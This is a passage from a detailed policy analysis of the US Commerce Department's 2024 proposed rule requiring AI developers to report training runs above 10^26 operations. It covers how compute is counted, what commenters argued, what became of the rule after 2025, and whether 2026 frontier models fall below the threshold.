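After sending a notice, a company would have had to report any new activity, or confirm that there was none, in each of the next seven quarters. If it sent only one notice, on 15 April 2025, its last confirmation would have been due on 15 January 2027. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* notes that companies that had completed the January survey would also have had to send quarterly updates.

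The binding text requires quarterly confirmations only from those who have already sent BIS a notice, so a developer whose own count always stayed at 9.6 × 10^25 would never have had to send BIS anything. In one passage of the background, however, BIS wrote that covered persons with nothing to report would only have to "affirm that fact to BIS each quarter". Given the definition of a covered person, that would have required every adult in the United States to email BIS four times a year.

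Mayer Brown says the penalty for not complying would be up to $10,000 or a year in prison under BIS's existing survey regulations, which also let BIS compel answers. The maximum fine is less than a ten-thousandth of the price of renting the chips for the example model. For a large company, the threat of prosecution and the publicity would have mattered much more than the fine.

### What the proposed rule left out

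A developer had to send a notice if its number of operations was high enough, but the notice did not have to include the number. BIS's questions had to cover the order's three subjects and other information about safety or national security. That list did not include the number of operations, but it was not exhaustive, so BIS could have asked for the number. BIS's cloud proposal had required an estimate from the provider, which was in a much worse position than the developer to make one.

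The two proposals came from the same agency eight months apart, and they differ in several other ways.

| | Cloud proposal, January 2024 | Reporting proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the estimate | The cloud provider | The developer |
| When a report is due | Within 15 days | On the next quarterly date |
| Is the number of operations required? | Yes, as an estimate | No |
| Must the filer certify the report? | Yes | No |
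| Run that outgrows its plan | Covered by an example | Not mentioned |
| Filing that turns out to be wrong | Filer must correct it within 15 days | Resubmission only if BIS finds it incomplete |

Neither proposal prescribed a method for estimating the total, allowed a margin of error or required the calculation to be shown. The words "could result" in the other proposal gave a provider with a wide range of possible totals some of the leeway of a margin. The September proposal had no equivalent, so a run either used more than 10^26 operations or did not, even though careful estimates for the same run could differ by a third.

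The September proposal also lacked a rule for runs that unexpectedly passed the threshold. If the developer of the example model had trained for four extra days and passed 10^26 operations on 16 April, the run would have been covered from that date. But the developer's next notice would not have been due until 15 July, when the model might already have been on sale for two months. A duty to report within 15 days of expecting to pass the threshold, as in the cloud proposal, would have removed most of that delay.

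BIS may have considered a test based on what the developer knew. The definitions at the end of the September proposal include "knowledge", citing the same export regulation as the cloud proposal, but the paragraphs that set out the duties never use the word. BIS probably carried the definition over from the cloud proposal, or left it in after removing a provision that used it.

A knowledge test would have helped with close cases. A developer that expected 9.6 × 10^25 operations by one reasonable method and 1.28 × 10^26 by another would have been aware of a high probability that its run was covered, so it would have had to send a notice. Without the test, the developer had to decide which method was right without guidance from the text. If it honestly chose the lower figure, prosecutors would have struggled to prove that it broke the rule wilfully.

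### Could BIS have checked a count?

BIS had the legal power to check a developer's total. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect a company's "books, records, and other writings", enter its premises and take sworn testimony, as BIS noted in the background to the proposal. An engineer with the developer's training logs could have recalculated the total fairly quickly. But BIS proposed no audits and did not require companies to keep the logs. Outsiders could not have checked the total, because everything companies submitted was confidential.

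BIS could have used the cluster reports as a rough cross-check on companies' reports of training runs. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second can perform at most about 7.9 × 10^26 operations in a quarter, or about 3 × 10^26 at 40% utilisation. Any company that owned one could have trained a model above the threshold within weeks. If a company reported such a cluster but no training run, BIS would have had good reason to ask how the company was using it.

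This check would have missed the developer of the example model. The developer's 30,000 H100s are well below the cluster threshold, so it would not have had to report them. If it used full recomputation but left the recomputed operations out of its count, BIS would have received neither a notice nor a cluster report that might have led it to ask about the count.

Commerce issued a mandatory survey within the 90 days, and at least some companies completed it, since the September proposal made provision for those that had. This suggests that an agency can identify the few relevant companies and get answers from them, but it does not prove that compute reporting is workable.

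The survey hardly tested whether companies can apply a threshold of 10^26 operations consistently. BIS picked the respondents, so it did not depend on companies to recognise that they were covered. Almost no models were near the threshold in early 2024, so most respondents could have miscounted their operations by a factor of two without changing their answer. No public record shows that BIS checked any company's figure against that company's logs or chips, or against another company's method.

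## What did commenters ask Commerce to fix?

BIS accepted comments on its proposed rule until 11 October 2024. In its Federal Register notice, it asked in particular how often companies should report, how BIS should collect and store the information, and what the thresholds should be. It did not ask how companies should count operations, but two trade groups raised that question, and both referred BIS to the same industry document for an answer. Other commenters were more concerned with whether BIS should rely on compute at all, or with how soon it would learn of an unplanned training run.

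### The request for a consistent method

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) told BIS that companies calculate compute in various ways, each with its own advantages, and asked for "a baseline degree of consistency". It recommended that BIS adopt seven principles from the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* made the same request and cited the same principles. The two comments probably weren't independent, because both also disputed BIS's estimate of 333 hours per company and asked for reports once or twice a year, and SIIA's sentence about consistency closely follows one in the Forum's brief. Still, they suggest that companies expecting to report did not think BIS had told them how to count.

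SIIA also discussed the January survey's benchmarks and its questions about model evaluations, so some SIIA members had evidently seen the survey. It noted that the Forum's members had agreed on their principles since BIS issued the survey. If the survey had come with a counting method, SIIA would presumably have asked BIS to keep or change it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained more generally that the proposal lacked the detail companies needed to comply. The Chamber gave the example of whether a company had to keep reporting the same cluster every quarter, but did not mention counting operations.

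CCIA also found the definition of "training" or "training run" unclear and asked BIS to list the kinds of activity that companies would not have to report, though it suggested none itself. The complaint was fair, but even with a list of exemptions, developers would not have known whether pre-training and reinforcement learning were one run or two, which was the main problem.

Exemptions can also make a total harder to check. Erben and colleagues advise regulators against excluding particular techniques, because usage logs can't separate two processes that share a chip. A developer might have to move the exempt work to separate hardware just to measure it. Erben and colleagues prefer to count everything that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, and to allow exclusions only under stated criteria. Such criteria would have served CCIA's members better than a list of exempt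 techniques, which BIS would have had to revise for each new technique.

### The Forum's seven principles

The Frontier Model Forum represents leading AI developers, so the trade groups were asking BIS to adopt a method written by the companies most likely to have to report. Those companies also know the arithmetic best. In short, the Forum recommends:

1. Count every numerical operation the same, whatever the precision of the numbers.
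2. Choose the method to suit the context. A developer can put the details of the model into a formula, or multiply the number of chip-days by the chip's peak speed.
3. Leave out recomputation.
4. Leave out discarded versions and branches of the model.
5. Treat several models as one only if the developer has trained them together, at least in part.
6. Accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.
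7. If several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, report only the best one in each period, for example every six months.

The Forum did not specify whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two, so BIS would still have needed Note 1. It also left out distillation, synthetic data and the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues based their own guidance on the Forum's but concluded that the Forum's needed additions to cover newer training methods.

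### Applying the principles to the example model

For the example model, the six-operations formula gives 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. The Forum's hardware method multiplies the peak speed of 30,000 H100s by 94 days, which gives 2.4 × 10^26, well above the threshold.

The Forum calls both methods valid but describes the formula as more precise and often preferable. SIIA asked for consistency, but under the standard it recommended, a developer could give two answers, one 2.5 times the other.

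The two answers differ because the Forum's hardware method leaves out utilisation, which was 40% in the example, so its total depends on how efficiently the developer used its chips. At 30% utilisation, the same training would have taken 125 days, and the method would have given 3.2 × 10^26 operations for an identical model.

The hardware method makes more sense as a screening test, and the Forum suggests using it for initial assessments. No chip can exceed its peak speed, so a result below 10^26 shows that the run was below the threshold. The developer's 30,000 H100s would need at least 39 days to reach 10^26 operations, so the developer could rule out any shorter run on those chips and use the formula only for longer ones. BIS could have made this a two-step rule that gave each developer a single answer.

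Recomputation causes a similar conflict. Leaving out the repeated work keeps the formula's total at 9.6 × 10^25. But the chip-days include the time spent on recomputation, and they don't show how much to subtract.

The 5% allowance can also affect whether the example model counts as over the threshold. If the developer's approximations left out 4.5% of the true total, the true total would be about 1.005 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The Forum would still accept the figure of 9.6 × 10^25, so the developer would not report.

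However, the short formula may leave out too much to qualify. It omits attention, which would add about 6% to the count. That exceeds the allowance, and attention is not among the Forum's examples of acceptable omissions, such as embeddings and normalisation layers. A developer who followed the principles strictly would therefore use a more detailed formula, get 1.02 × 10^26 operations and report.

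Other guidance is looser. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the EU's 2025 guidelines accept estimates within a 30% margin of error. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could skip detailed tracking of techniques that add less than 20%. These allowances save work, but they leave unclear whether a developer must report when the threshold falls within the margin of error. BIS could have required a notice whenever the true total might exceed 10^26. With a 5% margin, developers would have to report at an estimate of 9.5 × 10^25, which covers the example model. With a 30% margin, they would have to report at about 7.7 × 10^25.

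The Forum's principles do not always lower the count. If a developer combines several trained models into one and trains the result further, the Forum would count all the computing. For mixture-of-experts models built this way, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest.

The seventh principle would have reduced what BIS learned. Suppose a company turns one large model into a general assistant, a coding model and a biology model, all above the threshold. The Forum would require the company to report only the best one, chosen by benchmarks or its own overall judgement. That would probably be the assistant. BIS might have been more interested in the biology model, which the company could report voluntarily.

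### Casper and colleagues' counter-proposals

Casper and colleagues published their seven principles in 2025, after the comment period had closed. They criticise the Forum's industry guidance for its loopholes.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Leave out | Count |
| Discarded branches | Leave out | Count |
| Models never trained together | Treat as separate models | Object to this limit |
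| Choice of method | Depends on context | Object to this flexibility |
| Existing open resources, such as published models | Not covered | Leave out |
| Safety work | Not covered | Leave out |
| Estimates | Accept approximations under 5% | Accept reasonable estimates |
| Itemised report | Not covered | Require |
| Regular updates to thresholds | Not covered | Require |

The disagreement about discarded branches could matter most. Suppose the developer of the example model trains it on 20 trillion tokens, then trains two copies on another 20 trillion tokens each and keeps the better one. Training the finished model took 9.6 × 10^25 operations, but the developer used 1.44 × 10^26, including the discarded version.

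The Forum would leave out the losing version because the final model does not explicitly include anything from it. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare such experiments to earlier research, which also helps developers without counting towards any one model. That comparison works well for small experiments that teach a developer how to train models in general, but less well here, because picking the better of two versions is itself a way to get a better model.

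Counting every experiment would require someone to decide how to divide operations among models when, for example, a developer runs hundreds of small tests that help it design three of them. A reasonable compromise would be to count only the experiments that branch from a saved copy of the final model.

The Forum's principle should not have excused a discarded run that exceeded the threshold on its own. The proposed rule covered anyone conducting such a run, whether or not the company used the result, and someone could still steal an abandoned model's weights.

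The case for counting recomputation is mostly about enforcement. An inspector looking only at chip usage could not distinguish the repeated work from other work, so a developer could label some of its ordinary training as recomputation and subtract it. But even full recomputation accounts for only two of every eight operations, so an inspector would have good reason to question a developer who subtracted more than a quarter of the total.

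Casper and colleagues' objection to the limit on combined models seems weaker. Suppose a company offers a service that sends each question to one of three models, each trained separately with 9 × 10^25 operations. The Forum would treat them as three models below the threshold, although training them took 2.7 × 10^26 operations in total. Erben and colleagues reply that such combinations typically have few abilities beyond those of the individual models. The order and the proposed rule also referred to a model or a training run, so adding the three models' operations together would have required new wording.

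If existing open resources were left out, a company that fine-tunes someone else's published model would not have to count the original training. The proposed rule already had much the same effect. But Casper and colleagues also define a developer broadly enough to include several legal entities in a formal partnership. That could cover two partners who share the training of one model, a case the proposed rule could have missed.

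Casper and colleagues would exempt safety work so that a threshold does not discourage developers from doing it. Adding 5 × 10^24 operations of safety training to the example model would raise its total to 1.01 × 10^26 and trigger a report. At Heim and Koessler's price, that training would cost about $3.5 million. A company willing to pay that seems unlikely to cancel the work just to avoid a report, although it might if crossing the threshold brought heavier duties. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety is often hard to separate from capability. For example, training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful.

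The proposal for itemised reports is the most useful for counting. A developer could list pre-training, attention, recomputation, discarded branches and reinforcement learning separately, and BIS could then add up the items its rule covered. Companies would not have to agree on a single definition before they reported. But a developer whose own total was below the threshold would never send the list. BIS could have addressed this by setting a lower threshold for itemised counts, such as 5 × 10^25 operations.

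The EU has taken a step in this direction. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers must record how they estimated their compute, and may use either a hardware-based or an architecture-based method. These records at least let a regulator see why two companies' figures differ.

*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment to BIS written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommended that developers report the hardware they used for covered training runs, that chip-makers report large purchases, and that data centres report the type and number of their chips. BIS could then have checked a developer's account against the other two reports, although it would still have needed the chips' running time and utilisation to estimate the number of operations.

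### Performance instead of compute

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* rejected the compute threshold. The Center, part of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued that a model trained with a lot of compute might pose little threat, while a better-performing model trained with less might be far more dangerous. It wanted BIS to set performance thresholds and update them as capabilities and risks changed.

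Later models support the concern about what a compute threshold misses. A rule based only on 10^26 operations would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, no matter how precisely BIS defined an operation.

The main reply, as Heim and Koessler argue, is about timing. BIS wanted to know about training runs before they began, when there was no model to test. A developer could forecast the model's performance, but it would be much less certain of that forecast than of the number of chips it had booked.

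The Center for Data Innovation also pointed out that another part of Commerce, the AI Safety Institute, had published draft guidelines that assess risk by evaluating capabilities. This supports testing models more than using performance to trigger reporting, because the guidelines help a developer judge the risks of a particular model, while BIS first had to decide which companies to question. Once a company had notified it, BIS would have asked for red-teaming results, which are a form of performance evidence.

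Performance is also hard to measure consistently. For example, OpenAI's o3 model does much better with tools than without them, according to Epoch AI. A developer close to a performance threshold could stay below it by testing the model without tools or allowing it only one attempt at each problem. SIIA, which did not ask for performance thresholds, warned BIS that benchmarks are imperfect, change over time and carry some risk of gaming. The Center for Data Innovation did not propose a particular test or score, so BIS would have had to solve these problems itself.

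BIS could have used both kinds of threshold. A developer would report a planned run if it expected to exceed 10^26 operations, and would report any finished model that performed well enough on specified dangerous tasks. The second requirement would cover a highly capable model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, though only after training. It would also be a greater burden on small developers, because they would have to test their models to find out whether they were covered. Under a compute threshold, nearly all of them can rule themselves out with simple arithmetic.

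Like the Center for Data Innovation, the Frontier Model Forum favored thresholds based more directly on capabilities as a long-term goal. It wrote that compute was a useful proxy until those thresholds were ready.

### An interim threshold with regular updates

Several supporters of the rule took a similar view. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, called compute an imperfect measure but the best one available, and asked BIS to update the thresholds regularly. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed compute as "an interim and evolving threshold". Encode Justice wanted BIS to revise the thresholds twice a year and to modify or replace compute thresholds as soon as possible.

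MIRI expected the threshold to fall, citing research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the performance of a 10^26-operation model from October 2023 with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations two years later. To keep covering models of that ability, BIS would have had to cut the threshold to an eighth of its original level.

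BIS, by contrast, seems to have expected the threshold to rise. It wrote that updates to the technical conditions "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time". Erben and colleagues argue for an EU threshold that identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which on current trends would mean raising it four- to fivefold a year. Two years of such increases would raise the American threshold to between 1.6 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27.

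After two years, the higher threshold would be at least 128 times the lower one, a far bigger difference than any that comes from how attention or recomputation is counted. The thresholds diverge because MIRI's approach follows a fixed level of capability, while Erben and colleagues' follows the leading models. A model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when better models appear, which favours a falling threshold. But a falling threshold would also give the agency more reports to read.

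The number of reports could grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The lower American threshold in the example, 1.25 × 10^25, would be close to that. BIS had planned for at most 15 companies. One company can own many models, but BIS would still have needed far more staff.

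Frequent updates would also have required a rule for runs in progress. At MIRI's rate, each of Encode Justice's twice-yearly revisions would cut the threshold by about 40%. A developer might start a run of 8 × 10^25 operations in May, below the threshold, and finish it in August after BIS had lowered the threshold to 6 × 10^25. The commenters did not say whether such a developer would have to report. BIS could have applied each new threshold to all unfinished runs and given companies a short period to send any new notices.

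### Prompt notice of unplanned runs

MIRI suggested requiring companies to report unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week, instead of at the next quarterly date. It also wanted prompt notice of changes to plans already reported. It warned that companies might otherwise have an incentive to start risky runs just after filing a report.

The think tank IAPS recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that BIS be able to request extra reports between the quarterly dates. It also wanted companies and outside groups to develop the reporting standards together. Chaudhry asked that developers give notice within a week of discovering unforeseen dangerous capabilities. Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to request information in the two weeks before or after a large new training run, and in the two weeks before a model's release.

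The trade groups wanted fewer reports. SIIA and CCIA asked for one or two a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for one. The Chamber argued that BIS had underestimated the work, because a company would have to coordinate its lawyers, engineers, safety testers and the staff who forecast computing demand. That is a reasonable objection to answering detailed questions every quarter, but a weak objection to sending a short email about a new run.

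Annual reports alone would have left BIS with badly outdated information. Erben and colleagues estimated that a leading training run usually lasts two to four months, so a company could start and finish several between reports. MIRI wanted the reporting interval to follow the typical length of large runs, and said reporting less often than every six months would be insufficient. BIS could have largely addressed both sides' concerns by asking for detailed answers twice a year and a brief notice whenever a company started an unplanned run or changed its plans.

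The start of a one-week deadline period would still have depended on how the developer counted operations. If the developer of the example model counted full recomputation, its total would pass 10^26 on about day 73 of training. By the short formula, the total would pass 10^26 on about day 98, and only if training continued beyond the planned 94 days. The deadline periods for two developers with identical runs could therefore have started more than three weeks apart.

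## What became of the rule and its wording after January 2025?

BIS had not responded to these comments when Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which rescinded Biden's AI order along with many others. The rescission removed everything that existed only in the AI order: the instruction for Commerce to demand reports, the interim thresholds, and the definitions of floating-point and integer operations.

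Trump signed Executive Order 14179 three days after Biden's AI order was revoked. Some papers say the new order ended Biden's, but its text refers to Biden's order as already revoked. It required White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and it required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of a new policy of keeping the United States dominant in AI. The proposed reporting rule was an obvious candidate for such action.

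### The proposed rule

BIS seems to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the proposed rule. In April 2026, the AGORA database still listed the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed but not enacted. This is weak evidence, because AGORA had last collected the text in November 2024 and could have missed a later notice.

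For companies it made no difference. A proposed rule binds nobody, so no developer ever owed BIS a quarterly notice under it.

BIS could in principle still finish the pending rule, but it would have to rewrite the rule's statement of legal authority, which cites the Defense Production Act, a 2012 executive order and Biden's AI order. It would probably also need a new round of comments. The 2024 proposal relied on the claim that the threshold was above virtually all models in use, and a court would be unlikely to accept that as a description of the industry two years later.

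### The survey power

The other two authorities on that line, the Act and the 2012 order delegating the president's powers under it, did not depend on Biden. Trump has kept the 2012 order. In September 2026 he amended it to let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

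BIS could therefore still have sent AI developers another mandatory survey after Biden's order was rescinded, as long as the questions served national defence. But it no longer had a president's instruction to do so, and there is no public record of a second survey.

The Act itself has been less secure, because it expires unless Congress extends it. Ramish, Prince and Amorosi (2025), in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, report that most of the government's powers under the Act expired on 30 September 2025. CRS's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records that Congress revived them in November. It also lists four provisions that never expire, but the power to demand information is not among them. BIS therefore lacked that power for several weeks that autumn.

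If the proposed rule had been in force, a quarterly notice would have been due on 15 October 2025, in the middle of the gap. A developer with a run above 10^26 operations could have argued that BIS had no authority to ask about it.

Congress then extended the Act to 30 September 2026 (CRS, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). It has probably extended it again, because Trump invoked the Act on 22 October 2026 to expand petroleum capacity (EconoTimes, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity*, 2026).

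BIS would need a new way to count operations for any new survey, because the order's definitions are gone and Note 1, which counted a multiply-accumulate as two operations, never took effect. BIS could write its own definition, or it could ask each company for parameters, tokens, chips and running time and calculate the total itself. The second option seems better because BIS would use the same method for every company.

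### Executive Order 14409

Federal oversight of advanced models returned in another form on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos had become very good at finding security holes in software, and most of the order concerns cyber defence. Section 3 requires several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to test AI models' cyber capabilities. The process also sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a determination the order assigns to the director of the National Security Agency.

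The full text of this order, which the think tank CNAS reprinted with comments as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute figure, so some websites are wrong to report that it applies to models above 10^26 operations. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the tests, and because the process is classified, the public may never learn where the threshold is.

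Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

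Trump had cancelled a stricter version just over a week earlier, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, pushed successfully for the voluntary framework and the 30-day limit. Michelle Nie of CNAS notes that the cancelled draft had allowed 90 days.

The new test could cover a model that is dangerous in cyberattacks no matter how little computing went into it, but because the test is secret, a developer can't check its own plans against it. James Sanders of CNAS points out that the tests also leave out other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. He adds that the access period applies only to models that a company plans to release, so it would not cover a model used only for the company's own research.

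The government can also put pressure on AI companies outside the order, and this oversight is not always voluntary. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Executive Order 14409 does not change BIS's survey power. A duty to report is not a licence or a permit, and section 5 of the order preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". BIS could survey developers about compute while other agencies ran the classified tests.

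### The phrase in state law

The words "integer or floating-point operations" survived mainly in state legislation. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 of them, in nearly the same words as Biden's interim condition. It specifies, as the order did not, that the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", but it leaves developers to decide whether to count recomputation. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing on the model, so it covers planned runs and excludes a start-up that uses little computing to adjust someone else's model. A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the proposed rule's wording, "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", and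 also covered certain models distilled from a frontier model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. BIS wrote a fuller note on counting for its January 2025 export rule on model weights, but announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

### Frontier models below 10^26

A threshold of 10^26 operations is useful only if the models a government wants to hear about exceed it. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer operations than that to train. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability.

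In the LessWrong thread that backslashN started about these figures, Vladimir Nesov, an informed outsider, guesses which models fall on each side.

| Claude models | Nesov's guess | Above the old threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | Probably below 10^26 | Probably not |
| Opus 5.0 | Possibly below | Unclear |
| Opus 5.5 | Probably above | Probably |
| Fable and Mythos | Above | Yes |

Nesov had earlier put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations, on the assumption that Anthropic used about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing in 8-bit numbers. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov cut the estimate to about a quarter. The new guess is half as many chips working in 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half the speed. It gives the model 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each of them, or 27 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule,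 that makes

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 operations

Measured in factors of two, half of the correction came from the number format, which nobody outside the company can see. An agency relying on estimates like this one would have put the Opus 4 models at three times the threshold when they were probably below it.

### What the old threshold would have missed

If Nesov is right, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered Anthropic's largest models but missed several others that many people used for serious work. Anthropic would still have had to notify BIS about Mythos, and under the proposed rule that notice would have let BIS ask about every Opus model that met the definition of a dual-use foundation model, whatever its operation count.

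The interim conditions applied model by model, so Anthropic could have reported on Mythos and left out the smaller Opus models.

Under either text, the more serious gap is that a company whose best models all stay below 10^26 operations would never send a notice, so BIS would have no occasion to ask it anything. This gap is likely to grow. Nesov estimates that training methods new in 2026 need about a third as many operations for the same result. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, as Nesov supposes, a competitor using those methods could match it with 10^26 and would not have to report it.

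backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion, that Anthropic's figures are bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large amounts of compute. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. That seems right, and it applies to a domestic threshold too. A model below the threshold is a problem only if it can do something the government needed to know about.

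### Counting and placement

Better counting rules would not have brought most of these models above the threshold. For example, a Claude model with an arithmetic count of 5 × 10^25 operations would be consistent with Anthropic's remark that many models used considerably less than 10^26. Full recomputation would raise its total to about 6.7 × 10^25, and attention would add a few per cent. No reasonable way of counting the model's own training would bring it to 10^26. A precise definition would only have made its exclusion more certain. If that exclusion needs a remedy, the remedy is a lower threshold.

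Nesov's hypothetical Opus 4 model is closer to the line. Counting full recomputation raises its total from 7.3 × 10^25 to 9.7 × 10^25, just below 10^26, and adding another 6% for attention brings it to 1.03 × 10^26. Whether this model exceeds 10^26 therefore depends on the counting method. Anthropic's statement can't settle the question because, as Nesov remarks, it doesn't specify what kind of FLOP the company counted.

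Distillation could make a larger difference. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5. Counting Mythos 5's training operations too would put Opus 4.8 above the threshold regardless of its own total, though neither federal text clearly required this.

The right level for a lower threshold depends on its purpose. If the aim is to keep covering models as capable as those that 10^26 operations could produce in October 2023, the threshold would need to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations by December 2026. This assumes the eight-month halving time that MIRI cited, which gives 4.75 halvings over the 38 months. That threshold would probably be too low to be useful, since governments are no longer most worried about models with the abilities of 2023.

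Anthropic has proposed something in between. Its draft federal bill, which circulated in Congress in October 2026, classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks objects that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His objection has some merit, because 10^25 operations cost about $7 million at the price Heim and Koessler use, and many start-ups can afford that.

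Sacks's other argument is weaker. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports a claim that 10^25 FLOPs is about 100 times below the leading frontier models, which puts them at roughly 10^27. That figure may be right for the very largest runs, since Nesov expects Anthropic's next big model to take about 1.5 × 10^27. But most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26, and a threshold set at Sacks's figure would exclude nearly all of them.

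A lower threshold would not remove the uncertainty about counting. With the threshold at 10^25, a developer with an arithmetic count of 9.6 × 10^24 would face the same choice about recomputation as the developer of the example model did at 10^26. More developers would also be in that position, and many would have fewer engineers and lawyers to work it out.

Two other proposals from late 2026 don't count operations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. A limit on loss would automatically account for better pretraining algorithms, because loss measures the result of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable, including everything it learns from reinforcement learning. A company held to a limit on loss could do more reinforcement learning instead.

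California's government has recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Standards that apply to every company need no compute threshold, but the recommendations also include independent oversight of "powerful AI models", and the state would need some way to decide which models those are.
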